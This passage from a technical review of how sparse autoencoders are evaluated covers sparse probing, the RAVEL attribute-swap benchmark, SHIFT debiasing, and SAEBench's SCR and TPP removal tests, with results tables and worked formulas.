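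Their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They recorded that method's AUC on test data, then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the options. Adding an option can lower the test AUC. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner would switch to the SAE probe and the test AUC would fall by 0.02.

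This selection isn't possible when the validation data differ systematically from the test data. In the tests with wrong labels or shifted data, they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Best on validation data in 14 of 113 tasks; average test AUC slightly lower with them |
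| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels wrong | No average improvement |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

The result under standard conditions is unsurprising, because an SAE loses some of the activation's information and there is enough data to train an ordinary probe well. The other four conditions are more informative, because SAEs were expected to help there. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the experiments, except those on shifted data, on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage for SAEs.

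The selection procedure may be slightly unfair to SAEs, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. Entering several SAE probes raises the chance that one is selected because it happened to do well on validation data, and then does worse on test data. But ordinary probes also did better when the team compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline.

One possible cause of the failures on shifted data was that the SAE probes relied on latents with only an accidental connection to the task. To test this, they had a language model describe each of the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Using only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. A third task did not improve. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so accidental latents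 were not the main problem. The relevant latents themselves failed on the new texts, as the "living room" latent did in French.

The team also tested whether newer SAE architectures make better probes, using eight kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The newer ones were slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Advantages that disappeared

Several of the team's experiments at first favored SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that such results repeatedly misled the team and disappeared once they built a stronger baseline.

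The clearest example involves combining information from all the tokens of a text. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when both used the maximum over tokens. This comparison put the ordinary probes at a disadvantage. The maximum of an SAE latent measures how strongly a concept appears anywhere in the text, but the maximum of a raw coordinate does not, because each coordinate mixes many features.

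Kantamneni and colleagues at first saw a similar advantage. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes that used the maximum beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. Then they trained a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}} .$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. The learned vector $q$ sets each token's weight, and the learned vector $v$ is used to predict the concept from the token's activation. Adding this baseline to the options lowered the SAE probes' win rate to 8.7%.

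SAE probes also seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets when the team compared the highest test score of each kind of probe. When the team chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell which method would be better, so the earlier wins were probably luck.

Latents helped the team find faults in two datasets, a third apparent advantage, but ordinary probes pointed to the same faults. A latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences led the team to labeling errors in the CoLA grammar task. For example, it fired on "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset labels as grammatical. Logistic regression on raw activations flagged the same sentence. In the task of telling ChatGPT's texts from human ones, a latent for punctuation revealed that the two differ in their final periods. An ordinary probe for that task, run over millions of tokens of other text,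 was also most active on punctuation.

One part of the CoLA result does favor the latent. With the three language models' majority answers as corrected labels, the latent, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression were about equally accurate over all test sentences. On the sentences where the corrected label differed from the original, the latent was the most accurate and logistic regression was considerably worse, probably because a classifier with many adjustable weights can learn a dataset's systematic errors and a single latent is much less able to.

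The authors still think SAEs are useful for this kind of investigation. Sites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions of latents and examples of texts that activate them, which made it much easier to spot a problem. An ordinary probe also combines everything it uses into one direction. The authors expect that their baseline would have missed the accidental cue if it had been only the second or third most important one, while an SAE probe would have shown it as a separate latent. They suggest that SAEs might do better than other methods on a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretive work in a short time. They have not tested this, and their evidence for using SAEs this way comes from their experience with a few datasets.

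### A better classifier or a matching latent

An SAE can have a latent that matches a concept even if the SAE doesn't improve a classifier, so these negative results don't show that SAE latents fail to match concepts.

In the "living room" task, for example, one latent identifies the English phrase almost perfectly, but logistic regression on the raw activation already has an AUC of 1.00, so the SAE can't improve the classifier. The SAE did find a latent for the phrase without any labels, though, and an evaluator of decompositions wants to know whether it can do that.

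A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that even an ideal SAE, one that has found every feature of the model exactly, could lose to ordinary probes. On a task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the model may have no feature for the concept at any layer. A concept may also consist of more basic features than the k that the probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede in their paper that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

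A reply to the comment agreed that the results are not very important for someone who only wants to discover features, but still counted them against SAEs because a method that captures the model's own categories and misses the ones people care about is much less useful in practice. Both positions seem right, since the study is strong evidence against using SAEs to build ordinary classifiers but much weaker evidence about whether their latents correspond to the model's features.

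Conversely, a latent can classify well without matching the concept. Three of the 113 tasks are to decide whether a text belongs to a particular news topic, with a different topic in each task. The same latent reached an AUC of about 0.99 on all three. It can't detect three different topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. Another latent, with an AUC of 0.95 on questions about causes, was described as responding to phrases that begin with "Why?".

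How easily a latent for a different concept can predict the labeled one depends on the negative examples. In Gurnee and colleagues' example of a probe for politicians, a latent for people in general will do well if the negative examples are random words, and a latent for politics in general will do well if they are other people's names. Ruling out both latents requires both kinds of negative examples.

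A probe on 128 latents can be accurate even if each latent is only loosely related to the concept, so its score mostly measures how well the latents classify the concept together. A probe on a single latent (k = 1) gives better evidence that a latent matches the concept, as long as the evaluator also reads the texts on which that latent fires.

### What a high score leaves open

Even a latent that predicts a well-chosen label perfectly may be active on other things. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. Weak activity on the wrong texts can also leave the score unchanged because, as Chanin points out, the probe learns its own threshold. A latent with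 a value of 5 on nurses and 1 on everyone else gets the same accuracy as one with a value of 5 on nurses and 0 on everyone else.

The score also does not show that the language model uses the concept. The evaluator records the activations and never runs the rest of the model, so a latent would score equally well if later layers did not use it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from the feature being present in the activations to the feature explaining the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. To support one near the top, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behavior, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they set the French neuron to zero.

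Sparse probing also leaves out the decoder, so it tests when a latent fires but not what the latent adds to the activation. The probe uses only the latents' strengths, which come from the encoder, so shuffling the decoder's directions would leave the score unchanged. Suppose the "nurse" latent fires on exactly the right texts but has a decoder direction that mostly represents hospitals. It would get a perfect score, but a researcher who used that direction to make the model treat someone as a nurse would mainly be adding "hospital". Matching Pursuit is an exception because it computes its latents from the dictionary itself.

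## Testing whether one attribute can be changed alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for comparing many kinds of interpretability method, including SAEs. The evaluator decodes the altered latents and runs the rest of the language model on the result, so the test covers the decoder and the model's use of the concept, which sparse probing leaves out.

### Entities, attributes and prompts

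RAVEL has five types of entity. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, gender, country of birth, birth year, award year |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
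| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

The attributes of a type are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone makes some countries much more likely but doesn't determine which one it is in. Its latitude and longitude are only weakly related, although both are numbers.

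Most prompts stop just before an attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some look like entries in a data file, and some begin with solved examples. Other prompts, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mention an entity without leading to any attribute. Huang and colleagues took these from Wikipedia. They are useful when the evaluator needs only the model's activation on the name.

The dataset comes with two splits between training and test data. One holds out entities, so a method must work on cities it has not seen. The other holds out prompt templates, so the method must work on new wordings about familiar cities.

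The evaluator then keeps only the entities and prompts for which the model usually answers correctly without an intervention. If the model already gets Paris's country wrong, a wrong answer after an intervention can't be attributed to the intervention. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B and kept the entities and templates on which it was most accurate. This left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, and the model's accuracy on the remaining prompts was between 94% and 97% for every entity type. For latitude and longitude, they accepted answers within two degrees.

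### Swapping part of Tokyo into Paris

The basic operation is an interchange intervention, which gives part of one activation the value it has on a different input. Here Paris is the base, the entity whose activation the evaluator alters, and Tokyo is the source. With an SAE, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and save the activation at the chosen layer, on the last token of the name.
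2. Run the model on a prompt about Paris and stop at the same layer and the last token of that name.
3. Encode both activations, and overwrite the chosen latents of Paris with their values for Tokyo.
4. Decode the altered latents, put the result in place of the original activation, run the remaining layers and read the completion.

Suppose that four latents are active on one city or the other, and that the evaluator has chosen the two country latents.

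| Latent | Paris | Tokyo | Paris after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| French language | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Japanese language | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The swap has to include both country latents, because copying only the Japan latent would leave an activation that contains both countries. If the swap works, the model completes "Paris is in the country of" with Japan and still completes "People in Paris speak" with French.

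The second completion also tests the decoder. If the Japan latent's decoder direction included some of the direction for the Japanese language, the swap would add that too, and the model might output "Japanese".

Huang and colleagues copy values from a real input because most arbitrary values would put the model in a state that no text produces. This only partly avoids the problem, because combining values that each occur naturally may still produce such a state, as when Japan is paired with the French language.

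### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Let $F$ be the set of latents chosen for attribute $A$, and let $b$ and $s$ be the base and the source. Write $\mathrm{II}_F(b, s; B)$ for the model's completion of a prompt about attribute $B$ of the base, after the evaluator has copied $F$ from the source. With $n$ attributes, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}_F(b,s;A) = A_s\big],$$

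$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}_F(b,s;B) = B_b\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big].$$

Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the source's value, such as Japan. Isolation is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which it still gives the base's value, such as French. The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes.

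Chanin ran SAEBench's version of the test five times on the same public SAE that he used to compare the two versions of sparse probing. The mean Cause was 0.676 and the mean Isolation was 0.736, so

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \frac{0.676 + 0.736}{2} = 0.706 .$$

The average also varied much less between runs than either of its parts. An appendix to Chanin's paper instead uses "disentangle" for leaving the other attribute alone and "isolation" for the combined score. The numbers fit the original definitions, since 0.736 is the largest of the three scores and so can't be the average of the other two.

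Chanin's Disentangle score of 0.706 is only about 0.2 above what an evaluator could get without separating any attributes. Suppose the base and the source differ in every attribute. If the evaluator copies nothing, the model keeps all its answers, so Isolation is about 1, Cause is about 0 and their average, Disentangle, is about 0.5. If the evaluator successfully swaps everything, Isolation is about 0 and Cause is about 1, which gives the same average. Two SAEs with the same Disentangle score can also fail in opposite ways, so evaluators need to report both Isolation and Cause.

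### The original comparison on Llama 2

Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing what to copy. They tried every layer of Llama2-7B and reported the best result for each method. The scores below are Disentangle percentages, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | What it copies | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions of high variance that a classifier uses to predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
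| SAE | Latents that a classifier uses to predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on coordinates | Coordinates selected by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | The same, with training to preserve other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A set of directions learned by training on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
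| Multi-task DAS | The same, with training to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The coordinates are the individual numbers in the activation, which this literature often calls neurons. A mask can only copy a coordinate or leave it. DAS can copy along any direction. If $P$ projects a vector onto the learned directions, the altered activation is

$$x' = P x_s + (I - P)\, x_b .$$

With a base of (1, 2) and a source of (5, 7), the result is (5, 2) if the learned direction is the first axis, the same as copying the first coordinate. If the direction is the diagonal, the result is (5.5, 6.5). Both coordinates change, but the second is still 1 greater than the first, as in the base. DAS can therefore change an attribute that the model spreads over all the coordinates.

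DAS also uses much more information than an SAE. Its training examples specify the correct completion after each swap, and DAS adjusts its directions until the model produces that completion. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, and this experiment used the labels only to choose among latents the SAE had already learned. Huang and colleagues concluded that methods trained on swaps did well and methods with unsupervised features struggled.

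The scores for cities show what lies behind the averages. These are for new entities.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, and its swaps often disturb other attributes. Adding Isolation to the training lowers Cause somewhat but raises Isolation a lot. The SAE's result comes mostly from swaps that did very little. For language, its swaps almost never changed the language (5.0% Cause) but usually left other attributes intact (91.8% Isolation), which gave an average of 48.4%. Its country latents had the opposite problem, with 70.0% Cause and 40.4% Isolation.

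This comparison is now mainly of historical interest as an evaluation of SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, with 16,384 latents and a basic ReLU encoder. The SAEs in SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens. The method of choosing latents also put the earlier SAEs at a disadvantage, because the latents that best predict an attribute may not be the ones that determine the model's answer.

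### Four SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the second handicap. They trained a mask to select latents from four public SAEs by the effect of swapping them. They trained another mask on the raw coordinates as a baseline and used DAS as an upper reference.

GPT-2 small is an old and weak model, so they made the task easy. They tested only country and continent, put five solved examples before each question, and kept only cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model gives correctly. This left 40 cities. Pairing each of the 40 with all 40 gave 1,600 swaps for country and 1,600 for continent. They divided these swaps at random into training, validation and test sets, so the same city could appear in both training and testing.

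The results below are for layer 1, with swaps that should change the country but keep the continent. The last column shows the model's accuracy on countries when it receives the SAE's reconstruction without any swap. All values are percentages.

| Parts available for copying | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Accuracy without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
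| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the model's output and later activations | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the model's output | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Bloom SAE (ReLU) | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |

DAS shows that GPT-2 small represents country and continent in separable directions. An SAE whose latents covered those directions could have matched DAS, but none of the four came close. The OpenAI SAE did roughly as well as the coordinates across the layers, scoring 70% at layer 5 against 73% for the coordinates. The other three SAEs did worse.

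Even the 71% for coordinates involves little separation between attributes. The country mask copied 89% of the coordinates, which is close to replacing Paris with Tokyo altogether. The model probably kept the right continent in many of these tests because both cities were on the same one. The OpenAI SAE's mask similarly copied about 70% of the active latents, so it could change the country only by carrying over most of what the SAE represented about the other city.

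Poor reconstruction is another source of failure. The Bloom SAE at layer 1 had lost almost half the model's knowledge of countries before anyone swapped a latent, so a mask had little chance of producing correct answers. It is hard to explain why the Apollo SAE that left the model with 1% accuracy still changed the country correctly in 86% of swaps, and I'd be wary of drawing any conclusion about that SAE from either number.

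### SAEBench's learned mask

Karvonen and colleagues adopted the trained mask for SAEBench, with the multi-task objective from the original RAVEL experiments. Each latent $i$ gets an adjustable number $m_i$, and its value after the swap is

$$h_i' = \big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\, h_{b,i} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, h_{s,i},$$

where $h_{b,i}$ and $h_{s,i}$ are its values for the base and the source. The temperature $T$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.0001 during training. With $m_i = 0.5$, the swapped value is at first a mixture, 62% from the source and 38% from the base. At $T = 0.1$, 99% comes from the source, and by the end the latent is copied entirely. With $m_i = -0.5$, the mask ends by leaving the latent alone. The gradual change matters because gradient descent can't adjust a choice that is strictly yes or no.

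Training rewards the source's value for the target attribute in half of the 7,000 examples, and the base's value for another attribute in the other half. Another 3,000 examples form the test set. Karvonen and colleagues use cities, with the attributes country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with the attributes country of birth, field and gender. They keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. The test takes about 45 minutes per SAE after setup, longer than any other in the suite, and its standard datasets are specific to Gemma-2-2B.

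The RAVEL score also depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the activation. In the removal tests, SAEBench adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latents change. Karvonen and colleagues leave this error out of RAVEL because including it often lowered Disentangle by about 0.02. The model therefore receives only what the SAE can reconstruct, and it may get a fact wrong because the SAE lost it.

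RAVEL scores were unexpectedly highest for SAEs with an L0 above 400, well beyond the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in one latent, which makes those concepts harder to change separately. But a higher L0 also improves reconstruction, which alone should help the model answer correctly. The published scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

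### How much credit belongs to the mask

The mask has one adjustable number per latent, about 65,000 for the largest SAEs in SAEBench. Unlike the SAE, it is trained using the correct answers. A good score could therefore reflect either a well-organized dictionary or a mask trained to compensate for a poor one.

Chanin's experiments with damaged SAEs show that the mask alone doesn't account for an intact SAE's score. An intact SAE with about 16,000 latents scored 0.697. It scored 0.290 after Chanin shuffled its decoder directions among the latents, and an SAE with random weights scored 0.291. A new mask could not compensate for either change. But both damaged SAEs scored far below the 0.5 expected from leaving the model alone. With the reconstruction error omitted, a shuffled decoder gives the model a meaningless activation even if the mask copies nothing. Much of the drop must come from this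 damage, so the drop doesn't measure how well the intact SAE separates attributes. With a less destructive control, however, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random features could match trained ones on causal editing.

Training the same kind of mask on something that needs no dictionary better isolates the SAE's contribution. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included such comparisons in a general benchmark for interpretability methods and found SAE latents no better than coordinates. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, list published RAVEL scores for the city attributes under the MIB protocol, along with the score of a random set of directions. Half of the test pairs concern the target attribute and the rest concern another. The scores are percentages averaged over the model's layers.

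| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Random directions | 61 | 50 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 56 |
| Mask on coordinates | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Mask on PCA components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| Mask on SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
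| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |

Averaged across the six columns, the mask on SAE latents and the random directions both score 55.8%, the mask on coordinates scores 58.7%, and DAS scores 65.0%. Random directions probably do this well because swapping them changes little, which is the right outcome for half the pairs. Their higher score on continent fits this explanation, because two cities share a continent more often than a country.

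Averaging over layers understates how well an SAE can do. At its best layer for each attribute, the mask on SAE latents averages 62%, compared with 56% for random directions, 66% for coordinates and 73% for DAS. The SAE is clearly better than random directions, but the mask still does no better on its latents than on the raw coordinates. These scores are not comparable with SAEBench's 0.706, because the two versions use different data and train the mask differently.

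Muratore and Mathis also tested their own method, which learns directions from the model's answers instead of from correct labels. It scored below DAS in all six columns but above the other published methods in five. So a method doesn't need correct labels to separate these attributes better than a mask on SAE latents does, but it still needs a person to list the possible answers.

The mask may also hide a fault that other tests penalize. A sparse probe can use only k latents, but SAEBench's settings don't limit how many latents the mask may copy. If an SAE splits "Japan" into 50 latents for different contexts, the mask can select all 50, so the split doesn't lower the score. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several similar latents, and reports less splitting and less absorption. On RAVEL, however, its SAEs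 did about as well as the ordinary BatchTopK baseline, possibly because the mask can select all the latents that a concept is split into.

An evaluator can make the score more informative by reporting how many active latents the mask copied and how the same mask performs on coordinates. A Disentangle score of 0.7 from ten latents would be much better evidence for the dictionary than the same score from several hundred.

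### When the model itself ties attributes together

Even an SAE that found every feature exactly might not reach a Disentangle score of 1. Huang and colleagues point out that two attributes may not be separable in the model, in which case no choice of latents can give perfect scores on both Cause and Isolation.

In Llama2-7B, country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, despite their different training objectives. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the model, though all five methods worked on the same activations and could share a limitation.

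A hypothetical case shows how much this can lower the score. Suppose a model has separate features for cities' continents but a single feature for country and language together, and an SAE recovers these features without error. Swapping the country then always changes the language too. For country, Cause is 1 and Isolation is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so Disentangle is 0.75. Language also gets 0.75 and continent gets 1, so the SAE's average is 0.83.

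The model's later layers can produce the same effect. If a layer after the intervention computes the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan will also move Paris to Asia. Even if the SAE has separate latents for the two attributes and the swap changes only those for country, RAVEL counts the new continent as a failure of Isolation, because the test requires every other attribute to stay fixed, including those that follow from the one being changed.

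A supervised reference helps show how much separation is possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained multi-task DAS together with a mask and reached 0.87. If doing nothing scores about 0.5, Chanin's 0.706 is a little over halfway from there to the supervised result. A better method might exceed 0.87. That score may also overstate how well the model's own features separate, because earlier work found that a learned set of directions can change an answer through a pathway unrelated to the concept, as Muratore and Mathis note.

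Some low scores have causes other than entanglement. When Huang and colleagues tested multi-task DAS on new verbs, its Cause score for the past tense was only 1.2%. The dataset has 986 verbs and 986 different past tenses, so the correct answer for a new verb never appeared in training. The Isolation score was 88.4%, which means the method had mostly learned to leave verbs unchanged.

Scores also depend on the layer. For the country attribute in Llama2-7B, the Isolation score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. An SAE trained at layer 8 could score worse than one trained at layer 16 simply because the model had not yet separated the country from the city's other attributes.

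## Testing whether a concept can be removed without harming others

SAEBench's two removal tests, SCR and TPP, set a concept's latents to zero, whereas RAVEL swaps them. Both tests build on an experiment in which researchers examined latents one by one and decided which to zero.

### SHIFT: people choose what to remove

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted to correct a classifier whose training data don't distinguish the intended signal from an unintended one. They built an extreme case from the Bias in Bios dataset. Their "ambiguous" training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could do equally well by recognizing profession or gender. Their balanced test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

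The classifier was a logistic regression on activations from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, averaged over the tokens of each biography. Marks and colleagues also had ReLU SAEs for many places in the model, from the embedding (the vectors that enter the first layer) onward. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much zeroing each latent would change the classifier's loss on the training set, and keep the latents with large effects.
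2. Read the texts that activate each of these latents most strongly, and decide whether the latent is relevant to the task.
3. Zero the irrelevant latents whenever the model processes a biography.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data.

Step 1 left 67 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. They zeroed one that was active on female-related words in women's biographies and that made the model more likely to output "husband" or "née". They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". No step used a gender label or a text from the balanced set.

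The table gives percentages on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
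| 55 latents removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly detected gender, and SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender. Choosing latents by inspecting them worked as well as choosing them with gender labels. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none.

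The retraining result suggests that little usable information about gender was left. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the ambiguous data, so the retrained classifier could have relied on it again. However, its answers matched gender only 52% of the time.

### A task that pronouns can solve

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. Ten of the 55 latents belong to the embedding SAE. Embeddings do not yet combine information from different tokens, so these latents can respond only to individual tokens such as "she". Zeroing only those ten raised profession accuracy to 85.6%, with 72.3% for the worst group. Zeroing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

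The task doesn't require an SAE. The post reports training an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set after deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies. The probe's profession accuracy was 93.7% with activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, and 86.5% with activations from layer 4, where the original classifier was trained. The post criticizes the dataset and still describes SHIFT as a reasonable method.

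Other papers have continued to use the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SAEs specialized for rare concepts raise SHIFT's profession accuracy by 1.7%. This is weak evidence that the dictionary is better, because deleting a few kinds of words can raise accuracy more. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way of finding the relevant latents and reports accuracy similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's on three language models. The criticism matters less for this paper, because the main advantage it reports is that its method needs fewer latents and much less time.

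### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT so that it could score SAEs. In the version that SAEBench adopted, the evaluator follows these steps:

1. Build a biased set, such as male professors and female nurses only, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe on the model's activations for the biased set. This is the biased probe.
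3. Train a second probe to predict only the unwanted cue, here gender.
4. Rank the SAE's latents by how much each contributes to the gender probe, and take the top N.
5. Zero those N latents, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.
6. Measure how accurately the biased probe now predicts profession on the balanced set.

The ranking in step 4 uses an attribution score. For a latent with decoder direction $d$ and a probe with weights $p$, it is

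$$I = (d \cdot p)\,(\bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $\bar h_{\text{pos}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{neg}}$ are the latent's average strengths on positive and negative texts. Suppose $d \cdot p$ is 0.5 and the latent averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's. Its score is then 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. Zeroing the latent would narrow the average gap between the probe's outputs for women and men by exactly that amount, because the probe is linear. A latent that is equally active on both groups scores zero, even if it points in the same direction as the probe. SCR ignores the sign of the score so that latents for men count as well as latents for women.

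The 2024 paper also has a version closer to SHIFT. It ranks latents by their contribution to the biased probe and then asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet which ones are unrelated to profession. SAEBench omits this judge to avoid its cost and possible biases.

SHIFT zeroes latents in many parts of the model and lets later layers recompute their activations. SCR zeroes latents only at the layer where the probe reads, so it takes much less compute. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single good SAE was enough for the original task. One TopK SAE at layer 4 of Pythia-70M raised the biased probe's accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for ReLU SAEs throughout the model.

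The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} .$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. If these are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, the score is

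$$\frac{0.70 - 0.60}{0.95 - 0.60} = \frac{0.10}{0.35} \approx 0.29 .$$

Under the same formula, SHIFT without retraining has a score of 0.86. A score of 0 means the ablation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the probe worse.

### What the biased probe learns

SCR works only if the biased probe uses both signals. If the probe ignores gender, removing gender can't improve its accuracy. The score's denominator is then also small, so a tiny change in accuracy changes the score a lot.

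In half of the balanced set (male professors and female nurses), an answer can be right about both profession and gender. In the other half, every answer is right about exactly one of them. The average of the two accuracies therefore can't exceed 75%, so a probe that is more accurate on one is usually less accurate on the other.

The dominant signal depends on the language model. These are the 2024 paper's accuracies for professors and nurses, including the best result from any SAE after ablation.

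| Model | Gender before | Profession before | Gender after | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 77% | 72% | 52% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64% | 86% | 83% | 65% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the biased probe relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the experiment and removed profession to improve gender classification. How much the probe relied on each concept also depended on the training batch size. With large batches, its gender accuracy stayed below 55%, while smaller batches led it to use both concepts more evenly. The researchers kept only pairs of classes for which the probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both labels.

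An SCR score therefore depends on how the probe was trained as well as on the SAE, so evaluators should use the same biased probes for every SAE they compare. To reduce the influence of any one probe, the 2024 paper averages over several pairs of classes. SAEBench uses eight pairs, four from biographies and four from product reviews.

Using book reviews also avoids part of the criticism of SHIFT. Deleting pronouns and titles can remove most signs of gender from a biography, but deleting a similarly short list of words would not remove the sentiment of a review. For the biographies, evaluators could report how well a probe does after they delete the gendered words.

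### Targeted probe perturbation

Few datasets have the two labels per text that SCR needs, so Karvonen and colleagues designed TPP to work with one. The steps are:

1. For each class, train a yes-or-no probe on the model's activations to separate that class from a mixture of the others.
2. For each class, rank the latents by their attribution scores for its probe, and take the top N.
3. Zero one class's latents and measure the accuracy of every probe. Restore them and repeat with the next class.

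TPP keeps the sign of the attribution score and selects only latents that count as evidence for the class. An accounting latent may help the dentist probe by lowering the probe's output on accountants' biographies, but zeroing that latent would also damage the accountant probe.

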